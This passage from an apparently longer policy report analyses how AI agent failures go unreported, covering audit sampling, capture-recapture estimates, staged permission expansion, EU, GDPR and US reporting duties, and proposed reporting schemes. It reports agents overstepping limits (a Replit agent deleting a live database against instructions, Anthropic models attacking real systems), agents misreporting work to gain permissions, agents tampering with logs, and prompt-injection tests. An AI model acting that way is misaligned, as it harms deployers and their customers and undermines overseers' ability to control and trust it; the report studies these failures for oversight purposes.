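Suppose a provider has 100,000 sessions and 50 reports of failures. With the deployers' permission, auditors examine 2,000 sessions chosen at random and find 20 failures, of which deployers had reported one. The estimate of r, the share of failures that deployers report, is therefore 1/20, or 5%, which implies about 1,000 failures in total. With only one reported case in the sample, the 95% interval for r is wide, from about 0.1% to 25%, so the 50 reports could represent between 200 and nearly 40,000 failures.

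The same audit measures the failure rate much better than it measures r. Twenty failures in 2,000 sessions is 1%, with an interval of roughly 0.6% to 1.5%. An auditor who only wants to know how often the agent fails can therefore ignore the reports. An estimate of r is useful mainly for interpreting reports from unaudited periods.

For that purpose, r has to stay fairly stable, and it may not. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that public attention increases the number of incidents people report, while individual incidents may get less coverage as AI becomes routine. According to the paper, growing underreporting probably has a much larger effect. If r fell from 0.10 to 0.05 while failures doubled, the number of reports wouldn't change.

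Auditors would also need to estimate the reporting rate, r, separately for each kind of failure. Mengesha and colleagues describe how biases multiply as an incident passes through successive filters on its way to a database, favouring sudden, dramatic harm to people who can speak up for themselves. An r estimated mostly from deletions would therefore be far too high for leaks.

Audits miss failures too. Anthropic's first review of its cybersecurity evaluations found three incidents in which Claude had reached real systems, and a later review found a fourth. If auditors and deployers both overlook the subtle cases, the estimate of r will be too high. Suppose the 2,000 sessions contained 40 failures, but the auditors found only the 20 obvious ones. Deployers would then have reported 1 in 40 failures, half the estimated share.

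Random sampling is also inefficient for finding rare disasters. If an agent leaks a customer list once in 10,000 sessions, an audit of 2,000 sessions has about an 82% chance of including no leaks. Auditors would need about 30,000 sessions for a 95% chance of including a leak. They could instead sample more heavily from sessions in which an agent had a live key, as long as they corrected for the oversampling when calculating an overall rate.

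### Estimating the total from two lists

Biologists can estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and catching another batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch gives a rough estimate of the share of the lake's fish caught in the first. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains this method, called capture-recapture, and notes that people have also used it to estimate the number of faults in large software projects.

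Two lists of agent failures can take the place of the two catches. Suppose one list has 60 cases, another has 44, and 20 cases appear on both. The first list contains 20 of the second list's 44 cases. If it contains the same share of all failures, then:

estimated total = 60 × 44 / 20 = 132

Together, the lists contain 84 different cases (60 + 44 − 20), so the method suggests that another 48 are missing from both.

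The calculation assumes that every failure is equally likely to appear on a given list, and that being on one list doesn't make a failure more likely to be on the other. Lists that draw on the same press coverage break these assumptions. Suppose there were 300 failures and newspapers covered 132 of them. If both compilers pick their cases from the newspapers, the method will give an estimate of 132 failures. The estimate will leave out the other 168 because they couldn't appear on either list.

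*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of incidents involving children, drew on three public databases and found that all three relied mainly on English-language news, legal and regulatory reporting. Allmendinger and colleagues likewise say that databases built on media coverage overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. Because of this bias, Kumar and colleagues don't use the duplicates in their registry to estimate the total number of incidents.

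The estimate can also be too high. If one list covers mostly large companies and the other mostly hobbyists, they may share only 5 cases, and the estimate rises to 528. If the compilers recognise only 10 of the 20 shared cases because the descriptions leave out dates or product names, the estimate doubles to 264.

More elaborate methods can relax some of the assumptions. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) allows for lists that influence each other and for people who are harder to find, and its estimate of the number missed was higher than those of earlier studies. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses several reporting systems to estimate how many fatal incidents none of them recorded. But no formula can reliably count leaks that nobody is able to notice.

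For agents, two lists from very different sources would work better than two collections of news stories. One could come from a provider's search of its own logs and the other from a confidential survey of the same customers. Both would still miss some of the same incidents, so it would be safer to treat the result as a minimum.

### What a single report can prove

Incomplete reports are poor evidence of how often agents fail, but one well-documented case can prove that a failure is possible. In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's live database after he had told it to change nothing. His case proves that the agent could do this, even if no other Replit user had a similar problem.

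Reports can also show how a failure happened, though investigators may revise the explanation. In July 2026, Anthropic described its agents' attacks on real systems as mostly an operational failure, partly because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. Nobody disputed which models had acted, but Anthropic's September assessment concluded, according to Lemieux and Abouzeid, that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief.

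Reports are most practically useful for deciding what to test. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests of whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. Every test involves an attacker, but the registry includes 92 failures without one, such as running destructive commands and publishing material without being asked. Of these failures, 87 caused real harm. An agent could therefore pass all 1,054 tests and still do serious damage while trying to help, for example by deleting the shop's orders.

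A good test can then supply the rate that the report lacks. After its incidents, Anthropic recreated the circumstances and ran several models through them repeatedly. Claude Mythos 5 acted harmfully in about 80% of runs, and newer models in about 30%, according to Lemieux and Abouzeid. Those rates come from one artificial situation, so they don't measure how often the models misbehave in ordinary work. But they allow a fair comparison between models because they don't depend on anyone volunteering a report. The same approach could compare locked and unlocked agents on copies of the shop's database.

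### Should a clean record earn more permissions?

Deployers can't wait for perfect evidence before relying on an agent. The best argument for relying on a clean record comes from engineers who face a similar problem with self-driving cars. Americans have about one road death per 100 million miles driven. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites a calculation that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher. No company could drive that far before putting its cars on sale.

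Bishop and colleagues instead propose expanding a fleet in stages. At first, a company needs only enough confidence to run a few cars for a limited time. If nothing goes wrong, that experience supports a larger fleet for the next period. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) makes the same argument for new aircraft, whose fleets start small and gain experience as they grow. The shop could likewise give its agent a test key first, then access to product descriptions, and only later access to orders.

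The method depends on analysts hearing about failures. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that analysts may have to limit themselves to serious accidents, because people report and log those. A fatal crash is very hard to hide, so r is close to 1. A clean record is much weaker evidence that an agent isn't leaking data, because leaks are easier to hide.

For the shop's own decisions, r can stand for the chance that the shop notices a failure and traces it to the agent. Suppose, with invented figures, that r is 0.5 for a deletion and 0.05 for a leak, and that the shop has had 1,000 sessions with no known failure of either kind. The upper bound is then 0.6% of sessions for deletions and 6% for leaks. If restoring deleted data from a backup costs £100, deletions cost at most about 60p per session, which is probably less than the value of the time saved by turning off the prompts. If a leak costs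 £50,000, the same calculation gives £3,000 per session. The shop should expect to lose far less than that, but its clean record gives it almost no reason to rule the loss out.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It proposes using a reputation score or safety certificate to grant standing permissions for routine, reversible, low-stakes tasks, and adapting permissions to the risk in fields such as healthcare.

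Even an accurate record may not apply in a new setting. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which a self-driving system has completed 200 scenarios without failure in a new environment. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old environment raises the guaranteed confidence in its safety only from 84% to about 90%, even though the new environment is the easier one. Deployers who unlock an agent often move it to a harder environment, as Summer Yue did when she went from a small test inbox to her real one.

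*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) argues against relying on an agent's record alone. The test results and work history that would justify giving an agent more power often come from its own session, so an agent that misreports its work could earn permissions it doesn't deserve. A history of competent work also doesn't show that the agent would resist an attacker's hidden instructions.

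Zhang and Zhang propose that the user set a fixed ceiling in advance on what the agent may ever do. Good performance can unlock permissions only within that ceiling, and raising it requires a new decision by the user. They also want permission to lapse if the agent changes in a way the user didn't agree to, for example by adding a tool or switching models. This would prevent a shop from applying last year's clean record to a different agent with the same name.

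Other proposals require measured evidence before each increase in an agent's autonomy. *Soei* (2026) sets out five levels of autonomy for coding agents, from suggesting code to releasing it unattended. An agent must meet measured targets to move up, and it moves down automatically if later results worsen. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a working system for running scientific computing jobs, still requires a person to approve every job submission. Its developers would remove the approval requirement for a type of action only after evidence that the agent can perform that action reliably without human correction.

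Approval prompts can help collect that evidence, because each one gives a person the chance to record a mistake before it does damage. If the shop's developer reads 500 proposed database commands and rejects 10 as dangerous, the shop has measured an error rate of 2%. If the developer turns the prompts off, the shop loses both this measurement and the safeguard. The count leaves out any dangerous commands the developer approves by mistake, though, and most of the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a plainly dangerous command. The shop could estimate how many the developer misses by mixing in a few fake dangerous commands that do no harm, as that experiment did.

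Measurement is hardest to justify when tests cost more than the failures they would prevent. A shop with good backups doesn't need a formal study before letting an agent rewrite product descriptions. It should have much better evidence before giving the agent unsupervised access to customers' addresses, because the customers who would suffer from a leak had no say in the decision.

When a record already contains a failure, the deployer also has to decide how long a clean run should be before trusting the agent again. Salako and Muhammad found that the answer can depend heavily on details that records often omit. They considered a safety monitor that can fail by braking unnecessarily or by missing a real danger. In one comparison, restoring 95% confidence took about 10 trillion further correct decisions when the analysis accounted for the type of failure, and roughly a thousandth as many when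 analyses ignored it. Deployers face the same difficulty when an incident report records only that an agent "failed", because they can't tell whether the agent refused a harmless request or emptied a live database.

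## Who must report today, and what would bring in the missing reports?

Some laws already require companies to report agent failures, depending on the kind of harm and who supplied the system. Three invented cases, set for now in the European Union, show when these duties apply. The online shop's coding agent deletes the shop's database of orders. A travel company's customer-service agent emails one client's passport scan to another. A manufacturer's hiring agent wrongly rejects qualified applicants.

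### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's main reporting duty applies to "high-risk" systems. The act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, but not general coding or customer service, so only the hiring agent could trigger the duty.

The incident also has to be "serious", meaning that it leads to death or serious damage to someone's health, serious harm to property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. A wrongful rejection could qualify only under the last category, for example if the agent marks down women. If the agent instead misreads some file formats and drops those applications regardless of who sent them, there may be nothing to report, even though the applicants lose the same jobs.

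If the hiring agent does discriminate, Article 26 requires the manufacturer to immediately inform the agent's provider, then any importer or distributor and the national market surveillance authority, which polices products on sale. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the provider must also report to the authority as soon as it finds a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. This drops to ten days for a death and two days for a widespread breach of EU law or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first. It must also investigate, and it must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that might spoil the evidence.

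A manufacturer that can't reach the provider takes over the provider's duties. The law firm Freshfields says this includes cases where the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours. Freshfields was commenting on draft guidance. The European Commission consulted on that draft and a reporting template until November 2025.

Under Article 25, a deployer can also legally become the provider when it takes a general-purpose agent that isn't high-risk and uses it for a high-risk task. If the manufacturer built its hiring agent by giving an ordinary office agent access to the applications inbox, it might have to report its own incidents.

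Most of these rules don't apply yet. Article 73 took effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Article 26. It now applies from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The Omnibus also postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. Until those rules apply, it is hard to see which systems Article 73 could cover.

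The act may not cover some hiring agents even after December 2027. It will apply to high-risk systems already on the market by then only if their design later changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Providers update agents often, so coverage could depend largely on whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change.

Under the Omnibus, a company that makes both the model and the high-risk system built on it will usually report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, instead of a national authority. Article 55 separately requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. But a provider can only report what it knows about, and the manufacturer's hiring decisions may never appear in the provider's logs.

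People who run agents for purely personal purposes don't count as deployers under the act. Someone in Summer Yue's position, whose agent deletes her private email, would have no duty to report the deletion.

### Data-breach law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires the travel company to report the leak to the data protection authority, where feasible within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The company must also tell the client if the risk is high, as it could well be with a passport scan.

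The GDPR specifies what the notification must contain: the nature of the breach, roughly how many people and records it involves, the likely consequences, what the company is doing about it, and a contact. Nothing on that list requires the company to mention that an AI agent was involved, which model it used, or what permissions it had. The authority could therefore receive a full and timely report of a breach caused by an agent and record it as a misdirected email. The GDPR also doesn't require the company to tell the model's provider about the incident.

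The shop may also have to report the deletion of its orders, because the GDPR's definition of a breach includes the accidental loss or destruction of personal data, and the orders contain customers' names and addresses. If the shop restores everything from a backup within the hour, customers are unlikely to be at risk and the shop need only keep an internal record. If it can't restore the orders and customers lose money or parcels, it may have to notify the authority. These duties don't apply if the deleted database held only product descriptions and no personal data.

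Every US state has a breach notification law, but these laws typically cover unauthorised access to particular kinds of data, such as Social Security or bank account numbers. A shop that merely lost its own orders would normally not have to report the loss.

### State laws on advanced models

California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines by the very large amount of computing used to train them. These developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

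Such incidents include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. None of the three cases is close to meeting these definitions, and the companies involved aren't frontier developers anyway.

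From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, but it won't require this of the businesses that use their models. A company in Illinois would also have to check that state's SB 315, which may not have the same gap.

| Case | EU AI Act | GDPR | California and New York frontier laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent deletes the shop's orders | No duty | Shop notifies the authority within 72 hours, unless risk to customers is unlikely | No duty |
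| Customer-service agent leaks a passport scan | No duty | Travel company notifies the authority within 72 hours, and the client if the risk is high | No duty |
| Hiring agent wrongly rejects applicants | From December 2027, manufacturer tells the provider and the authority, and the provider reports within 15 days, if the rejections breach fundamental-rights law | No duty, if no data was lost or exposed | No duty |

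All of these duties apply only after something has gone wrong. If the shop's developer refuses the deletion at the approval prompt, nobody has to report the near miss.

### What US agencies ask for voluntarily

In their voluntary October 2026 guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA ask for reports of near misses. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents.

The National Law Review summarises the reporting practices the agencies recommend. An organisation whose agent causes a control incident should notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised or exploited, including those it only passed through to reach its target, and give their technical staff timelines and transcripts. After meeting any legal duties, the organisation should voluntarily send details of incidents and near misses to specialist centres at NIST and the NSA. These reports should cover what the agent did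 without permission and why, as well as which systems it broke into. The agencies also recommend sharing information with the public.

The agencies also recommend that organisations create channels for affected outsiders to report incidents to them. This could help when the victim is the first to notice.

Even a conscientious deployer who followed this guidance would leave some incidents unreported. The travel company's leak might count as a control incident if no attacker caused it. But the hiring agent was doing the job it was instructed to do, although badly, so its wrongful rejections probably would not count.

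Voluntary guidance can still have legal effects. The National Law Review expects these practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company behaved reasonably. It also notes that the guidance doesn't address privilege, the rule that can keep communications with lawyers out of court, and suggests having a lawyer direct investigations where appropriate. A company that takes this advice might investigate more thoroughly but share less of what it finds.

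MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering adding a separate part on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions to its main incident-response guide. That part would suit ordinary deployers better. Participants in NIST's May workshop also wanted stronger contract terms on who notifies whom, according to ExecutiveGov. A large customer could write such terms into its next contract without waiting for a new law, but the online shop has little power to negotiate with an AI company.

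### A confidential, neutral recipient

Creating a body with no power to punish deployers could bring in more reports. It would accept reports in confidence, remove names and publish the lessons, much as NASA does for pilots. This would help with the last step in the chain, telling an outsider.

Wei and Heim describe NASA's system as the gold standard for voluntary reporting to a body that isn't a regulator. They reviewed nine industries and found that a single system rarely serves both learning and punishment, because people who fear a fine won't volunteer a report. Regulators may not want the reports either, if a large number would make them look bad. Wei and Heim suggest that learning and punishment could require separate systems.

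Confidential reporting of agent failures exists on a very small scale. Two of METR's 44 cases came from companies that shared them anonymously. NIST, which isn't a regulator, now invites voluntary reports, but it shares that role with an intelligence agency, and the guidance includes no promise that a report will stay out of court. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, describes information sharing as an exchange among frontier developers, researchers, governments and civil society, and doesn't list small businesses that use agents.

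In the earlier calculation, the online shop would lose £1,000 by reporting the deletion, even with full legal protection. If a short form also cut the cost of staff time from £2,000 to £500, the shop would gain £500, as long as it still got help worth £1,000. A neutral body wouldn't provide that help by only collecting reports, but it could also put the shop's technical questions to the provider without revealing who was asking.

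Protecting deployers who report might excuse carelessness. A shop that ignored two warnings and then lost its customers' data shouldn't escape the consequences by reporting the loss. The law could avoid this by protecting only the report itself. Customers' lawyers couldn't quote the report, but they could still demand the logs and question the developer, and a court could still award full compensation. To stop deployers from destroying the logs and then claiming protection, the law could protect reports only from deployers who had kept their logs.

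In the EU, a report under Article 55 is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This protects the reporter less than a ban on using the report in court would, because the facts in it could still help a claimant.

With the invented figures given at the start, even a very successful recipient of reports would leave most failures unreported. If it raised the share of traced failures that deployers report from 25% to 75%, the overall probability of a failure being reported would rise from 5% to 15%.

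### Reporting as a condition of unlocking

A provider could require deployers to agree to report failures before they can turn off approval prompts or give the agent a live key. This scheme is hypothetical and doesn't come from a published proposal for agents, though one may exist.

Some permissions for risky activities already come with conditions. Companies testing self-driving cars on California's roads have to report their collisions, many of which never reached the AI Incident Database. OpenAI has restricted some advanced models to customers who let it keep sensitive content for safety monitoring. This gives OpenAI more to review but doesn't require customers to report what went wrong.

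Once a month, the agent software could require every deployer who had unlocked it to answer whether the agent had done anything harmful or broken a limit, even if the answer was no. An analyst could learn more from 900 deployers who answered "no" than from 1,000 who said nothing, especially as the provider already knows how many sessions each of them ran. The question might also prompt a few deployers to check their logs. But those who never check will honestly answer "no", so the requirement would mainly get deployers to report incidents they had already noticed and do much less to help them notice others.

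The permission would have to depend only on whether the shop answered the question, not on what it answered. If the shop lost its unlocked agent for reporting a deletion, it would soon report none. The provider also has an interest in a low count, so a copy of each answer should go to somebody else.

Some deployers would avoid the condition by running a model on their own hardware. Suppose unlocked agents cause 1,000 failures and deployers report 5% of them, or 50. The new condition raises the share to 20%, but deployers responsible for 300 of the failures move to their own hardware and report nothing. The remaining 700 failures would produce 140 reports, nearly three times as many as before. The number of reports would fall below 50 only if the deployers who moved were responsible for more than 75% of the failures.

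If the most careless deployers leave first, those who stay will make unlocked agents look safer than they are. Those who leave may also lose the provider's automatic checks, so the scheme could cause some failures as well as reveal others. A short question asked only for the riskiest combinations, such as a live key without approval prompts, would give deployers less reason to leave. Some would still move to a competing provider that asked no questions, unless a regulator or the whole industry adopted the same rule.

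### Records that the agent software sends by itself

Agent software could create incident records without a person writing them, for example whenever an agent deletes more than a set number of rows, an automatic check blocks a dangerous command, or an agent carries on after the user tells it to stop.

The EU AI Act will require logs for high-risk systems, and deployers will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the act doesn't specify log fields for an agent's tool use, memory changes or delegation to other agents. They add that if an attacker compromises an agent gradually, the logs might be gone before anyone notices. The US agencies recommend keeping time-stamped logs that are hard to tamper with and that include actions a safeguard rejected.

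Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* proposes a short standard record for serious incidents and near misses. It would cover the agent's task and tools, what the agent did beyond the task, the evidence for this, how people detected and contained it, the effect on others, and the conditions under which work resumed. Software could fill in some of these fields immediately, but a person would have to add others, such as whether a customer was harmed. Having the software also send the record is this report's hypothetical extension of these proposals.

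Automatic records would make it much easier to trace damage to an agent, because they would name the agent even if it had used the developer's password. In the invented figures, if 100% of failures left a record instead of 80%, and deployers traced 90% of the failures they noticed instead of 50%, the reporting probability would rise from 5% to about 11% (1 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.25), even if people remained just as reluctant to report. If the software also sent the record to an outsider, the outsider could learn of a failure that matched one of the software's rules even if nobody at the shop noticed it.

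Automatic reporting would miss failures that match no rule. For example, it would miss a hiring agent that undervalues women's applications, because the agent runs no unusual commands. Tesla's automatic crash data similarly missed most minor crashes. Analysts also couldn't fairly compare the number of reported deletions, which the software records automatically, with the number of reported biased decisions, which depends on somebody complaining.

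Broad reporting rules would create a lot of work. In Anthropic's study of agents, about 8,000 of roughly a million actions looked irreversible. If software sent a record of each of those 8,000 actions, and each record cost as much to review as the $24 NASA spends on an aviation report, the reviews would cost $192,000. Most of the records would describe an agent doing what its user wanted. It would be cheaper to count most of them automatically and have people review a random sample.

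The records might also expose secrets. The shop could reduce this risk by keeping the full log and sending only coded fields, such as the model version, the permissions in force and the type of action. The software could add to the report a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the log. Changing even one character of the log would change the hash, so an investigator who later obtained the log could check that nobody had altered it since the report. The shop could still delete the log, but its absence would be obvious.

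A database of these records would attract attackers because it would identify companies that run agents with live keys and no approval prompts. Pustozerova and colleagues' experts warned about attacks on the reporting system. The organization that holds the records should remove the companies' names as soon as it no longer needs them to follow up.

The agent must not be able to edit the evidence either. A TechRadar article recommends relying on logs from the system the agent acts on, and treating the agent's account as an unverified claim. At the shop, the database should record the deletion somewhere the agent's key can't access.

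### A channel for affected outsiders

The person who received someone else's passport scan knows about the leak before the travel company does. But if she replies to the email, her message may go back to the agent. A reporting channel for outsiders would let her reach a person at the company, or someone independent if the company does nothing.

This would fix two steps, noticing the harm and reporting it, without relying on the deployer's honesty. In 18 of the 59 incidents in Manifold Security's ledger, someone other than the deployer noticed the harm first. Wei and Heim also cite research showing that product safety improves when the public can report problems to regulators, particularly if those regulators have the power to act. They give the example of pesticides, for which the US gathers reports from farm workers, doctors, laboratories and poison control centres because no single group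 sees all the harm.

Governments have begun to create channels for reporting problems with AI. According to Wei and Heim, China has required AI services to give users a way to report problems since 2023, and California's SB 53 creates a hotline for the public. But the passport leak would fall well outside SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident. In the EU, anyone who believes a company has broken the AI Act can complain to an authority. The Omnibus lets the AI Office use its powers in response to a complaint before opening a formal investigation, but only for the systems it supervises.

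Outsiders can't use a reporting channel if they don't know an agent was involved. Every email an agent sends could state that an AI agent wrote it and give a reference number and a contact. This wouldn't help a customer whose address leaked from a database, because she receives no message. Once Article 26 applies, deployers will have to tell job applicants when they use a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. An applicant would still have trouble recognising a wrongful rejection, because she sees only her own result. Someone would have to compare many applicants to find out whether the agent rejects women more often.

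An open channel would probably attract many irrelevant complaints. Suppose it receives 10,000 reports, of which 200 describe real agent failures, and a first check passes 90% of those and 5% of the rest. Investigators would then have to read 670 reports, of which 180 (27%) would describe real failures. That is manageable, but the check would have discarded 20 reports of real failures.

Some reports would be deliberately false. A competitor might invent a leak to damage the travel company and use AI to write hundreds of convincing complaints. Reference numbers would help, because the channel's staff could ask the company to match each number to a message its agent had sent. Victims of a database leak wouldn't have a number, so staff shouldn't reject every report without one. They could treat unmatched reports as leads and publish a company's name only after confirming what happened.

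### A paid panel of deployers

The methods described so far depend on someone complaining, someone admitting a failure or a software rule matching the event. An independent organisation could look for failures directly by recruiting a panel of randomly chosen deployers, paying them a flat fee and having auditors read a random selection of their agents' sessions. Medical researchers do something similar when they search patients' records for unreported side effects.

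This panel is also a hypothetical design, not taken from a published proposal for agents. The US agencies recommend that organisations work with independent external auditors, but their advice is mainly meant for AI laboratories. In a pilot, Anthropic gave outside researchers only combined results and left out business accounts, so the pilot couldn't show whether a particular shop had noticed a deletion and not reported it.

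Suppose the panel has 400 deployers and the auditors read 50 sessions from each, 20,000 in all. At £300 per deployer and £10 per session, the audit would cost £320,000. If agents fail in 1% of sessions, the auditors would find about 200 failures if they missed none, at a cost of £1,600 each. This would be an expensive way to collect incident reports, but the auditors would also know how many sessions went well.

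The 20,000 sessions would tell them less than 20,000 unrelated ones, because one badly configured agent tends to fail repeatedly. Survey statisticians adjust for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of sessions per deployer and ρ measures how similar one deployer's sessions are to each other. With m = 50 and ρ = 0.02, the design effect is about 2, so the panel's estimate of the failure rate would be only as precise as one from about 10,000 unrelated sessions. Recruiting more deployers and reading fewer sessions from each would therefore give a more precise estimate for the same number of audited sessions.

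The deployers who agree to take part may be unusually careful, and people may behave better when they know someone will read their logs. The organisers could compare the panel's settings with those of all the provider's customers to see how unusual its members are. Many deployers couldn't lawfully hand customers' data to an auditor without extra safeguards, so auditors might have to work on the deployer's premises or see only redacted logs, in which some leaks would be harder to spot. The fee shouldn't rise with the number of failures found, because some members might then cause failures to earn more.

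A panel could also test the other proposals before anyone imposed them on every deployer. The organisers could offer a random half of the members a protected, confidential way to report and leave the other half with whatever exists now. The auditors would then check how many of the failures they found in each half had already been reported by the deployer. If members had reported 20 of 100 failures with protection and 5 of 100 without it, the difference would probably be real, even allowing for repeated failures by the same agents. If the two halves reported about the same number, fear of liability might matter less than people think, and the money might be better spent helping deployers notice failures.
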